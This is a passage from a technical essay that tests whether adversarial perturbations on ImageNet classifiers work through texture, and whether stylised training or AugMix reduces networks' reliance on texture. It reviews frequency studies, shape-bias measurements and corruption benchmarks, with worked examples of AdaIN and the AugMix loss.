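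The account applies even to data that are not images. Ilyas and colleagues worked through a mathematical case in which each class follows a normal distribution. In a small invented version, suppose items in one class average +10 on measurement A and +1 on measurement B, while those in the other average −10 and −1. The standard deviation is 10 for A and 0.25 for B. The best classifier weights each measurement by its average in the first class divided by its variance, which gives 0.1 for A and 16 for B, and checks whether the weighted sum is positive.

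| Item from the positive class | A | B | Total | Predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical item | 10 | 1 | 1 + 16 = 17 | Positive |
| A lowered by 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 + 16 = 16.8 | Positive |
| B lowered by 2 | 10 | −1 | 1 − 16 = −15 | Negative |

B varies so little within each class that it is an excellent predictor, but this also means that a small change to B is enough to flip the prediction. Nothing in this example resembles a texture. Some non-robust features in photographs probably are textures, but we cannot tell what proportion from the relabelling experiment, because it measures only whether the perturbations help a network classify.

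### Fine detail is not the same as texture

Spatial frequency describes how rapidly brightness changes across an image. Any image is a sum of regular waves of light and dark. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a wave with two cycles makes bands 56 pixels wide, and a wave with 112 cycles alternates at every pixel. Broad areas of colour depend mostly on low frequencies, and fine speckle depends on high ones.

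An image's high-frequency content is not the same as its texture. Fur and sand contain high frequencies because they are full of fine detail, but sharp outlines need high frequencies too. For example, a row of eight pixels that crosses the edge of an object might have four values of 100 followed by four of 120. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses to split images into waves, assigns about 82% of the variation in this row to the lowest-frequency wave and 18% to higher-frequency waves. Removing the higher-frequency waves would blur the outline. Some textures, such as the stripes of a zebra photographed at close range, consist largely of low frequencies.

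Fine detail helps networks classify images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs with all but the highest frequencies removed. The remaining patterns were almost invisible to people, but the networks' accuracy was above 50%. These patterns are good candidates for the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, as Yin's group also suggested. Networks given only the lowest frequencies, which looked like simple blobs of colour, had an accuracy above 30%.

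Yin and colleagues then measured the frequencies of adversarial perturbations. Those made on an ordinary network were spread evenly across all frequencies. They contained more fine detail than natural photographs, which are mostly low-frequency, but they also had low-frequency content. Perturbations made on an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, much like photographs.

Removing fine detail is therefore a poor defence. Ordinary networks in the same study were sensitive to added waves at all but the very lowest frequencies, so an attacker who knows that a defender filters out high frequencies can use lower ones. Yin and colleagues gave this as the reason JPEG compression fails as a defence.

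In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) calculated which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a network's output, and found that the answer depends on the dataset. Higher frequencies had the most effect for CIFAR-10, while low to middle frequencies did for ImageNet and its smaller derivative, TinyImageNet. The difference persisted when the researchers used VGG-16 instead of ResNet-18 and when they shrank the ImageNet pictures, so neither the architecture nor the image size seems to explain it.

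They also trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies missing. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. An attacker who wants to change what an ImageNet network relies on has good reason to work at low frequencies. In another test, Maiya and colleagues restricted the attack itself to chosen frequencies, and on ImageNet the lower ones again did more damage. (With a budget per pixel value, the restriction is imperfect, because keeping only the sign of each gradient entry puts some high frequencies back.)

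Other studies found a larger role for fine detail. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes work in which successful universal perturbations (single patterns that fool a network on many images) consisted mainly of high frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 networks are sensitive to both high-frequency and low-frequency perturbations, while TinyImageNet networks are much more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. It attributes this difference to both the dataset and the network's own bias toward certain frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still calls the findings contradictory and cites attacks that became stronger by using both high and low frequencies.

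Much of the conflict over which frequencies adversarial perturbations contain disappears when results are compared on the same dataset. Most transfer tests of stylised training and AugMix use ImageNet, where the evidence points to low and middle frequencies. This rules out the claim that perturbations are just high-frequency noise, but they could still work through texture, since many textures are coarse enough to lie at those frequencies.

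### Misleading textures in unaltered photographs

*Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) studied whether misleading textures explain mistakes on ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that ImageNet networks confidently misclassify. The collection's creators called these pictures "natural adversarial examples", but they are unperturbed photographs, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here.

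The researchers first ran a ResNet-50 on 362,880 synthetic texture images of 56 kinds, such as "grid" and "fluffy". The network gave more than 25,000 of them an object label with over 96% confidence, although they contained no object. From these outputs, the researchers calculated how strongly the network associates each texture with each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To name the texture in a photograph, they compared the network's output probabilities for that photograph with its associations for each texture and chose the closest match.

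By this method, over 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs had a texture other than the usual one for their correct class. In up to 60%, the texture was the usual one for the class the network wrongly predicted but not for the correct class. Hoak and colleagues concluded that texture bias explains the mistakes.

This conclusion is too strong, because the method infers a photograph's texture from the network's output. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a bird "honeycomb" because of the shape of a fence in the background. Its output resembles its output for honeycomb-like textures, so the method assigns the photograph that kind of texture whether or not it has one. The method itself therefore produces some of the mismatch between texture and correct class in misclassified photographs. The same problem affects a second result, that accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher on photographs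 with the usual texture for their class.

Human judgements give the method some independent support. Ten graduate students each viewed 200 photographs and picked the best of four texture names for each one. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. But those photographs came from the ordinary ImageNet validation set, most of which a ResNet-50 classifies correctly. The students did not check the misclassified photographs on which the main claim depends.

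Even a perfect version of this study would provide little evidence about premise 2. It would show that a strong, visible texture can mislead a network, which the cue-conflict images had already made likely. A perturbation within the usual budget can change each pixel value by at most 16 levels in either direction, and it might mislead the network in a different way.

### What targeted perturbations look like

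*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that deliberately uses texture. The attack adjusts an image to bring its Gram matrices closer to those of a photograph from the class the attacker wants the network to predict. In one example, the network classified a beacon with a suitable texture as a "nautilus". The attack succeeded 98% to 99.8% of the time on the network used to create it, and 20% to 35% on a different network.

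An attacker can fool networks by adding another class's texture to an image, and the effect sometimes transfers. However, this attack did not limit the change to each pixel value and also used the ordinary loss towards the chosen class, so texture may not fully explain its success. Bhattad and colleagues also built an attack that only recoloured the image, and it transferred 18% to 31% of the time, so by that comparison texture has little advantage over colour.

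Attacks within the usual budget are not explicitly designed to use texture, so their output is more informative. In *S4ST*, Liu and colleagues described recognisable content from the target class in images from their strongest targeted attacks. In one, a bird's crest turned into the windows of a church loft. In another, the background behind a flock of geese took on the texture of a conch shell. The effect was clearer when they used several surrogates. They concluded that the attack manipulates both local objects and textures.

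The conch shell fits premise 2 well, but the church windows fit it less well because a window has its own contour, which makes it closer to the local shape that Burgert's group found so important. The researchers were giving their impressions of selected pictures, and did not measure how often each kind of change occurred or which kind shifted the attacked model's prediction. A person may also notice the conch texture most easily while the network responds to something fainter.

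Naseer and colleagues instead trained a second network, called a generator, to produce the perturbed image. The generator learns to make the features of altered photographs match those of real photographs from the chosen class, such as fire trucks. This objective doesn't distinguish a fire truck's texture from its ladders and wheels, so it rewards any change that brings the features closer.

Their method also smooths the generator's output with a 3-by-3-pixel blur to reduce high frequencies, then clips each value to stay within the perturbation budget. The images still transfer well, and the blur made the attack more effective. Clipping can reintroduce some sharp edges, so the final perturbation is not purely smooth. Still, if transfer depended mainly on the finest detail, blurring should have weakened the attack. *S4ST* gives similar evidence. Its images kept much of their effect under JPEG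 compression strong enough to lower the attacked models' accuracy on ordinary photographs.

These results support a weaker premise than the one the defence relies on. Transferable perturbations change features that several networks share, and some of those features are probably textures, but none of these studies measured whether texture accounts for most of the effect. The linear classifiers from the Hermann group's work could help test this, because they predict shape and texture separately from a frozen network's outputs and could be applied to images before and after an attack. If the texture prediction changed to the attacker's class and the shape prediction did not change, premise 2 would have direct support.

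Without such a measurement, we cannot rule out that a network trained to ignore texture would resist part of a perturbation and still respond to the rest. Its resistance would depend on which of the surrogate's features it no longer uses, including any unrelated to texture.

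## Training on images with randomised textures

Premise 3 is that stylised training or AugMix makes a network rely less on texture. Stylised training uses Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted copy of ImageNet that Geirhos and colleagues created. A ResNet-50 trained on these images usually classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. However, this network had already learned from ordinary photographs, and later work suggests that stylised training makes networks more robust for reasons other than shape bias.

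### Repainting a photograph

The paintings come from Painter by Numbers, an online collection of 79,434 images. For each photograph, the program takes these steps.

1. It picks a painting at random, cuts out the largest possible square and shrinks the square to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. It runs the photograph and the painting separately through the first layers of VGG-19, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. Each image becomes a grid of 28 by 28 positions, with the outputs of 512 filters at every position. The 784 outputs of one filter make up a channel.
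3. It rescales and shifts each channel of the photograph to give it the same mean and standard deviation as that channel of the painting.
4. It runs the result through another network, the decoder, which turns it back into an image.
5. It saves the image with the photograph's original label.

The rescaling method is adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN, which Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, define as

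$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

Here *x* is a channel of the photograph, *y* is the same channel of the painting, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions. Suppose a channel has only two positions, with values 1 and 3 in the photograph. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and +1. If the painting's channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the new values are 4 × (−1) + 10 = 6 and 4 × 1 + 10 = 14.

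The average and spread now come from the painting, but the second position still has the larger value. The same holds for a full channel, because AdaIN applies the same multiplication and addition at every position. If a filter responds to a certain kind of brushstroke, a painting full of those strokes gives it a high average output. AdaIN raises the photograph's average to match, but the filter's output is still highest in the same places. The boundary between an animal and its background therefore stays roughly where it was.

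AdaIN copies less information about a painting's texture than a Gram matrix contains. It copies the mean and standard deviation of each channel, which determine the diagonal entries of the matrix and describe each filter on its own. The other entries also depend on which filters respond in the same places, and AdaIN keeps the photograph's correlations between filters. Huang and Belongie nevertheless got similar results when they trained the decoder to match Gram matrices instead.

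The decoder turns the AdaIN output into an image with the new texture. Huang and Belongie trained it on about 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings, using a two-part loss. The first part keeps the VGG-19 features of the finished image close to the AdaIN output, which preserves the photograph's layout. The second part penalises differences between the finished image and the painting in the mean and standard deviation of each channel at four layers of VGG-19.

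A user can also weaken the effect by averaging the original and altered features before decoding. An equal mixture would change the values 1 and 3 to 3.5 and 8.5 instead of 6 and 14. Geirhos and colleagues applied the effect at full strength.

Geirhos and colleagues chose AdaIN partly for its speed. Huang and Belongie timed AdaIN at 0.027 seconds for a 256-pixel image, compared with about 14 seconds for an older program that adjusts the pixels step by step. At those speeds, 1.2 million photographs would take about nine hours with AdaIN and more than six months with the older program. Geirhos and colleagues also wanted their training and test images to come from different programs, and they had used the step-by-step method to make their cue-conflict test images.

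### Why texture stops predicting the label

The program ignores the label when it picks a painting. Suppose a training set has 1,000 cats and 1,000 elephants, and 20 images in each group get thick, swirling brushstrokes. Half of the swirling images are cats, so the swirls don't help the network distinguish the two animals. Fur and elephant skin did help, but the repainting has covered them. The network can lower its loss on new images only by using what the repainting left in place, such as outlines and the arrangement of parts.

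This works less well on the training images themselves. The program repaints each photograph only once, so the network trains on the same version in every pass through the data. Each painting supplies the style for about 15 photographs on average, and a large network could memorise which labels go with a particular painting. That would not help it classify new images, because their paintings are also chosen at random.

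In *Stylized ImageNet*, the page that accompanies their code, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues say that stylising heavily distorts local textures but leaves object shapes more or less intact. They tested this with BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that cannot use the arrangement of patches. The table gives the share of test images for which the correct class was among each network's top five predictions, when the network was trained and tested on the same kind of image.

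| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The smallest patches lost most of their value, as expected if the repainting destroys fine texture. But the BagNet with 33-pixel patches, which can contain an eye or part of a wheel, still succeeded on nearly half the images without any information about the whole object. Stylised training therefore discourages reliance on texture much more than reliance on local shape, which Burgert's group found to be very important to ordinary networks.

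Repainting also replaces the photograph's colours and contrast, including those of the background. A network trained on repainted images loses several cues at once, so a change in its behaviour may not come from the loss of texture.

### The stylised networks

Geirhos and colleagues trained three versions of ResNet-50. They trained the SIN model for 60 passes through the stylised images, and the SIN-IN model for 45 passes through a combined set of stylised and ordinary images. They then fine-tuned the SIN-IN model for 60 more passes through ordinary ImageNet to produce the third version, which they call Shape-ResNet.

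The last column of the table shows error on 15 kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C, a standard set of test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. Errors are scaled so that AlexNet's is 100, and lower is better.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Shape bias | Corruption error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 76.1% | 22% | 76.7 |
| SIN model | 60.2% | 81% | 77.3 |
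| SIN-IN model | 74.6% | Not reported | 69.3 |
| SIN-IN model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76.7% | Not reported | 73.8 |

The SIN model's shape bias of 81% is the main evidence for premise 3. Some of the increase may only reflect worse texture recognition, as Kim and colleagues warned, but that could still be enough to defend against texture changes. The model also loses 16 percentage points of clean accuracy, which is a more practical problem. The SIN-IN model avoids most of this loss, but its training images include ordinary photographs in which texture still predicts the label. The 81% figure is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the SIN-IN model prefers shape.

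In the researchers' own tests, the SIN model beat the ordinary network under noise, reduced contrast and almost every other distortion. Its results on ImageNet-C were more mixed, with lower error under Gaussian noise (71.2 against 79.8) but higher error under defocus blur (88.8 against 74.7) and JPEG compression (89.3 against 76.8). The SIN-IN model improved on the ordinary network for all 15 corruptions except zoom blur and brightness.

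Geirhos and colleagues suggested that blur lowers the SIN model's accuracy because paintings contain a lot of high-frequency detail and the network relies on sharp edges. If so, stylised training reduces the network's dependence on the original textures but not on fine detail in general.

The fine-tuned version was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered photographs. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar gain with the larger ResNet-152, from 78.3% to 78.9%. They took this as a sign that stylised images are useful extra training data. But the fine-tuned networks also had more training, which could also explain the gains.

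Fine-tuning also appears to leave a lot of texture information in the network. In *Permuted AdaIN*, Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf (2020) froze the fine-tuned ResNet-50 and trained a linear classifier on its last layer of features to recognise 64 kinds of surface texture. The classifier was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 89.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The test does not measure how much the network uses this information when it classifies objects.

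### All three networks started from ImageNet weights

Geirhos and colleagues report in an appendix that they started their networks from ImageNet-trained weights throughout their experiments, because these gave better results than random weights. The SIN model had therefore already learned to classify ordinary photographs before it was trained "only" on stylised images.

The SIN model had the correct class among its top five predictions for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the researchers concluded that features learned from stylised images work well on natural ones. The possibility that some of those features survived from the earlier training weakens this conclusion.

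The SIN model started as an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, which also affects how we should interpret the transfer attacks. Attackers usually use an ordinary ImageNet network as the surrogate, often a ResNet-50 too. If the SIN model kept features that the surrogate also uses, perturbations could transfer to it more easily than to a network trained only on stylised images from the start. A high attack success rate against the SIN model would then understate what texture randomisation could achieve.

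How much the networks inherited is unknown. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, started at 0.1 for both the SIN and SIN-IN models. Nuriel and colleagues used the same starting rate for ordinary ImageNet training, so the stylised training could have changed the weights substantially. The SIN model's shape bias also changed greatly, but this can happen while a network keeps many of its old features.

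### Related training methods

Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues (2018), in *Style Augmentation*, repaint images while the network is training, so a photograph can appear in a new style each time. Their style-transfer network describes a style with 100 numbers. Instead of choosing a painting, they draw these numbers at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the styles in Painter by Numbers. To control the strength, they mix the random style *r* with the photograph's own style *P*(*c*):

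$$z = \alpha r + (1 - \alpha) P(c)$$

With α = 0 the photograph barely changes, and with α = 1 it takes on the random style completely.

Jackson and colleagues tested the method by training on shop and webcam pictures of office objects and testing on pictures from a better camera. A ResNet-50 reached 48.8% accuracy with no augmentation, 61.4% with random styles and 77.8% with a mix of seven traditional alterations. Combining random styles with the traditional alterations raised accuracy to 92.2%, so each provided a benefit that the other did not. In *Data Augmentation Through Random Style Replacement*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2025) restyle only randomly chosen areas of each image. They report better performance and faster training than with earlier style augmentation, but the unchanged areas still contain textures that predict the label.

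Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, pass each image through a set of filters with random weights and use the result as a new colour image. Random convolution needs no paintings or style-transfer network. They draw each weight of a *k*-pixel-wide filter from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(3*k*²). The filter adds up 3*k*² weighted inputs, one per colour at each pixel, so this variance keeps the output on about the same scale as the input.

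The same filter acts on the whole image, so patches that looked alike usually still do. A lawn may turn into purple speckle, but the speckle is similar throughout and the lawn's border stays in place. A filter one pixel wide changes only the colours, while one seven pixels wide also scrambles details smaller than seven pixels but leaves larger shapes intact. Xu and colleagues choose the width at random for each image. They also train the network to give similar predictions for three random versions of the same photograph, an idea they took from AugMix.

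In one experiment, a small network was trained on 10,000 handwritten digits and tested on four other collections of digits. Randomly filtering 10% of the training images raised average accuracy from 53.5% to 69.2%. Those filters were one pixel wide, so this gain came from random colours, not random textures. Adding wider filters improved the results further.

Permuted AdaIN resembles stylised training but has a different aim. Nuriel and colleagues apply the AdaIN formula inside the classifier during training. At each convolutional layer, with a probability of 1%, the method randomly swaps channel means and standard deviations between the images in a batch. This raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 77.1% to 77.7% and made its features better at distinguishing textures.

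That second result seems odd because the method uses the same formula as Stylized-ImageNet. Nuriel and colleagues argue that swapping means and standard deviations changes overall properties such as brightness and colour but keeps fine detail. When they swapped these statistics inside a network trained to reproduce its input, one picture took on the colours of another but kept its own details. The decoder behind Stylized-ImageNet was instead trained to match the statistics of paintings at several layers, which probably explains why it replaces texture when the formula alone does not.

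Li and colleagues' shape-texture debiased training also keeps texture useful, because the network has to learn both the shape label and the texture label of each conflicting image. Any protection the method gives therefore can't come from teaching the network to ignore texture. The method improved a ResNet-152's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 11.1 on Stylized-ImageNet.

The title of *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (Naseer et al., 2020) is misleading for readers who know Stylized-ImageNet. The paper describes a form of adversarial training that uses the style and content of an image from another class to make stronger adversarial examples, so its results are not evidence about texture randomisation.

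### Separating stylisation from shape bias

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness of their stylised networks to shape bias. But repainting also makes the training images far more varied, which could improve robustness by itself. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (2021) by raising shape bias without using paintings.

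They worked with 20 ImageNet classes and ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. To supply shape without texture, they used an edge detector to turn each photograph into white lines on a black background. They also repainted these edge maps in the styles of paintings, and made blends by averaging each photograph with its repainted edge map, pixel by pixel. The baseline network trained only on photographs. Each of the others trained first on one kind of altered image, then on altered images and photographs together. All the networks reached about 87% clean accuracy, so differences in their accuracy on corrupted images do not come from differences in clean accuracy.

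The researchers counted shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images whose two categories were both among the 20 classes. The values in the shape bias column below come from applying the usual formula to these counts. The last column shows the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
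| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Edge maps raised shape answers from 11 to 46 but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The blended images gave the best accuracy but only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylisation helps because it is strong augmentation that stays close to natural images, and that the increase in shape bias is mostly a byproduct.

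Their argument depends partly on how one measures shape bias. They counted shape answers, and the edge-map network gave more than the network trained on stylised photographs (46 against 34). The usual formula reverses the order, because the stylised network gave almost no texture answers. The sample of a hundred images is also small. However, a separate test supports their ranking. When they cut photographs into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the tiles, the edge-map network kept 28% of its accuracy and the stylised network 36%, so the edge-map network depended more on the arrangement of the object's parts.

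The main conclusion holds under either measure. The edge-map network had a much higher shape bias than the ordinary network but was no more robust. The network trained on blended images was the most robust, despite having a lower shape bias than the networks trained on other altered images. The pattern also held for ResNet-50 and in a larger experiment with 200 classes. In that experiment, training on stylised photographs gave 52.4% accuracy on corrupted images, and adding a first stage of training on edge maps increased the number of shape answers but lowered accuracy to 47.7%.

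The experiment is weaker evidence that shape bias contributes nothing. In the second stage of training, the researchers gave stylised photographs full weight in the loss but edge maps only 1% as much weight as photographs, because a larger weight for edge maps reduced clean accuracy. The edge-map network therefore had much less exposure to altered images at the end of its training, which may account for some of the gap. White lines on black also look very different from photographs, so learning to recognise them may not help a network find the same shapes in a noisy picture.

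Even so, the study is a reason to be careful with premise 3. If a stylised network resists an attack, the cause could be its training on varied images, even if its shape bias is high. Testing this would require attacking networks that differ in shape bias but were trained on equally varied images.

Mummadi and colleagues also found that a network can become more shape-biased without learning new filters. They froze the filters of a network trained on photographs and used stylised images to adjust only the numbers that rescale and shift each channel. On the cue-conflict images, shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, and texture answers fell from 39 to 13 out of 100. The network evidently had useful shape features already, as the Hermann group's linear classifiers had suggested, and the adjustment gave them more influence. Its texture filters were still in place, so a perturbation could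 still change their outputs. Whether that changed the prediction would depend on how much influence those filters had kept.

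## How AugMix works and how it differs from texture randomisation

AugMix distorts each training photograph in several random ways, blends the results with the original, and penalises the network when its predictions for the different versions disagree. Unlike stylised training, it keeps the photograph's own textures. Two groups have measured the shape bias of an AugMix ResNet-50 at about 30%, compared with just over 20% for an ordinary one. Training only on stylised images raises shape bias far more, so premise 3, that the training reduces reliance on texture, is much weaker for AugMix.

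### Building a training image

The distortions come from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for useful combinations of image alterations. Hendrycks and colleagues used nine of its operations. Five move the picture's content: horizontal and vertical shifts, horizontal and vertical shears (which slant the image), and rotation. The other four change pixel values. Posterising rounds them to fewer levels, solarising inverts the bright ones, equalising spreads them evenly over the range, and autocontrast stretches them to fill it.

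The researchers left out changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and also Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. These overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, their main test, and a network that had practised on brightened photographs would have an unfair advantage there. They used no noise or blur for the same reason. (The version of Hendrycks and colleagues' method in torchvision, a standard software library, includes the four colour and contrast adjustments by default, so ImageNet-C scores for networks trained with it may not be comparable.)

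To make one training image, the program takes these steps.

1. It picks three operations at random, each with a random strength, and applies either the first, the first two or all three in sequence. The result is called a chain.
2. It makes two more chains in the same way, starting from the original photograph each time.
3. It averages the three chains, pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
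4. It blends this average with the original photograph, using another random weight, *m*.

As a formula, with $w_i$ for the weight of chain *i*:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

AugMix draws the three chain weights from a Dirichlet distribution and *m* from a Beta distribution. At the default setting, every set of three weights that add up to 1 is equally likely, and so is every value of *m* between 0 and 1. The original photograph therefore makes up half of the final image on average. Hendrycks and colleagues added the blending because long chains of distortions soon produce unrealistic pictures.

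Here is the blend for one pixel value that starts at 120, with invented weights.

| Chain | What happens at this position | New value | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A shift moves a darker patch here | 80 | 0.5 | 40.0 |
| 2 | Posterising rounds 120 down | 96 | 0.3 | 28.8 |
| 3 | A rotation moves a value of 215 here, and solarising inverts it | 40 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

The contributions add up to 76.8. If *m* is 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 76.8 ≈ 103. It has fallen by 17, slightly more than an attacker with ε = 16 could change it.

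### The consistency loss

The program makes two AugMix copies of each photograph, and the network predicts class probabilities for the original and both copies. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_1;\, p_2)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which uses only the original photograph. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. To compute it, average the predictions to get *M*, then measure how far each one lies from *M* and take the mean:

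$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k} \text{KL}(p_k \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, M) = \sum_c p(c) \ln\frac{p(c)}{M(c)}$$

Suppose a network that knows only cats and dogs sees a photograph of a cat and its two AugMix copies.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Distance from the average (KL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.226 |
| First copy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second copy | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.184 |
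| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | |

The divergence is (0.226 + 0 + 0.184) / 3 = 0.137. *How to augment your ViTs?* (Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues, 2021) gives the AugMix setting of λ as 12, so the penalty is 12 × 0.137 = 1.64. The classification loss is only 0.105, because the network assigns 90% probability to the right answer for the original. The total is about 1.75.

If the network had instead given "cat" a probability of 60% for all three images, the penalty would be zero and the total loss would be 0.51. This is much lower, even though the network would be less confident about the original photograph. The classification term is still necessary because a network could avoid the penalty by giving every photograph the same prediction.

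Most of AugMix's benefit comes from the varied images, and the consistency loss contributes less. In one experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more filters in each layer, and tested it on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The error rate was 26.9% with ordinary training, 17.0% with one random chain per image, 13.1% with blended chains, and 11.2% with blended chains and the consistency loss.

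The software company MosaicML tested the image blending from AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues' method, without the consistency loss. Blending alone raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points, compared with the 1.5 points published for the full method. MosaicML also warns that AugMix can make training take 1.1 to 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the network. At the upper end, AugMix no longer saves training time compared with adversarial training.

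### Results on corrupted images

Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with several other training methods on ImageNet, including their own version of stylised training. The table gives their ResNet-50 results. Corruption error is again the ImageNet-C score relative to AlexNet's. The flip rate, also relative to AlexNet's, measures how often the prediction changes between neighbouring frames of a short video as the picture gradually tilts, brightens or otherwise changes. Lower is better for both.

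| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 80.6 | 57.2 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 72.8% | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix and stylised images | 74.8% | 64.9 | 38.9 |

AugMix improved on ordinary training for all 15 corruptions without losing clean accuracy. Error fell most for altered contrast (from 79 to 58) and motion blur (from 84 to 66). AugMix excludes direct contrast changes, but equalising and autocontrast also alter contrast, and a blend of shifted copies looks somewhat like motion blur. Some test corruptions may therefore have been more similar to the training images than intended. This similarity cannot explain the gains on noise, such as the drop from 79 to 65 for Gaussian noise, because nothing in AugMix resembles noise.

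Hendrycks and colleagues trained the stylised network in this comparison from random weights, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had started from ImageNet weights. Stylised images still lowered corruption error, so that benefit doesn't depend on earlier ImageNet training. Adding AugMix lowered it further, which suggests that the two methods help in partly different ways.

AugMix also improved calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. AugMix cut the average calibration error across four architectures from 5.7% to 3.6% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and from 23.0% to 8.5% on corrupted ones.

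Hendrycks and colleagues did not report any adversarial attack on an AugMix network. Their closest test added one regular wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network's error rate exceeded 80% for some high-frequency waves, while the AugMix network was far more robust to middle and high frequencies. But they tested every network with the same waves, rather than choosing waves to exploit a particular network's weaknesses.

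### Does AugMix reduce reliance on texture?

AugMix leaves texture useful for classification. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that its images preserve much of the "local statistics", which is close to a definition of texture. A rotated cat still has fur, and posterised fur has fewer shades but the same pattern of hairs. Unlike in stylised training, fur still goes with the label "cat", so using it still helps the network classify images correctly.

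Blending could weaken some fine textures, though. Suppose one-pixel stripes alternate between 100 and 150, and the program blends 60% of the original with 40% of a copy shifted by one pixel. The stripes then alternate between 120 and 130, so their contrast drops from 50 to 10. A large outline would survive with a faint copy beside it, and the consistency loss would be lower for a network that relied on the outline. A shift of two pixels, however, would leave the stripes unchanged.

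Researchers can measure the overall effect with cue-conflict images. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ImageNet networks that all used the ResNet-50 architecture and differed only in their training. The AugMix network had a shape bias of 30%, compared with 21% for ordinary training and 81% for the SIN model. Kim and colleagues got figures similar to these for AugMix and ordinary training, and also measured two networks for which Geirhos and colleagues had not reported a shape bias. The last two columns of the table show how well each network ranked the correct class when a picture contained only shape or only texture.

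| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape score | Texture score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| AugMix | 32% | 0.729 | 0.528 |
| SIN-IN model | 37% | 0.725 | 0.514 |
| SIN-IN model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 23% | 0.680 | 0.537 |

AugMix made the network considerably better at recognising shapes and only slightly worse at recognising textures. The drop in the texture score is probably real, because the 95% confidence intervals for AugMix and ordinary training do not overlap. But the AugMix network still classified by texture in about two thirds of the cue-conflict decisions that matched either cue.

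The SIN-IN model is much closer to AugMix than to the SIN model. Its shape bias is only 37%, and its texture score is statistically indistinguishable from AugMix's. Adding ordinary photographs to the training set evidently restores most of the preference for texture. If the SIN-IN model resists an attack better than an AugMix network does, these small differences in texture use are unlikely to explain why.

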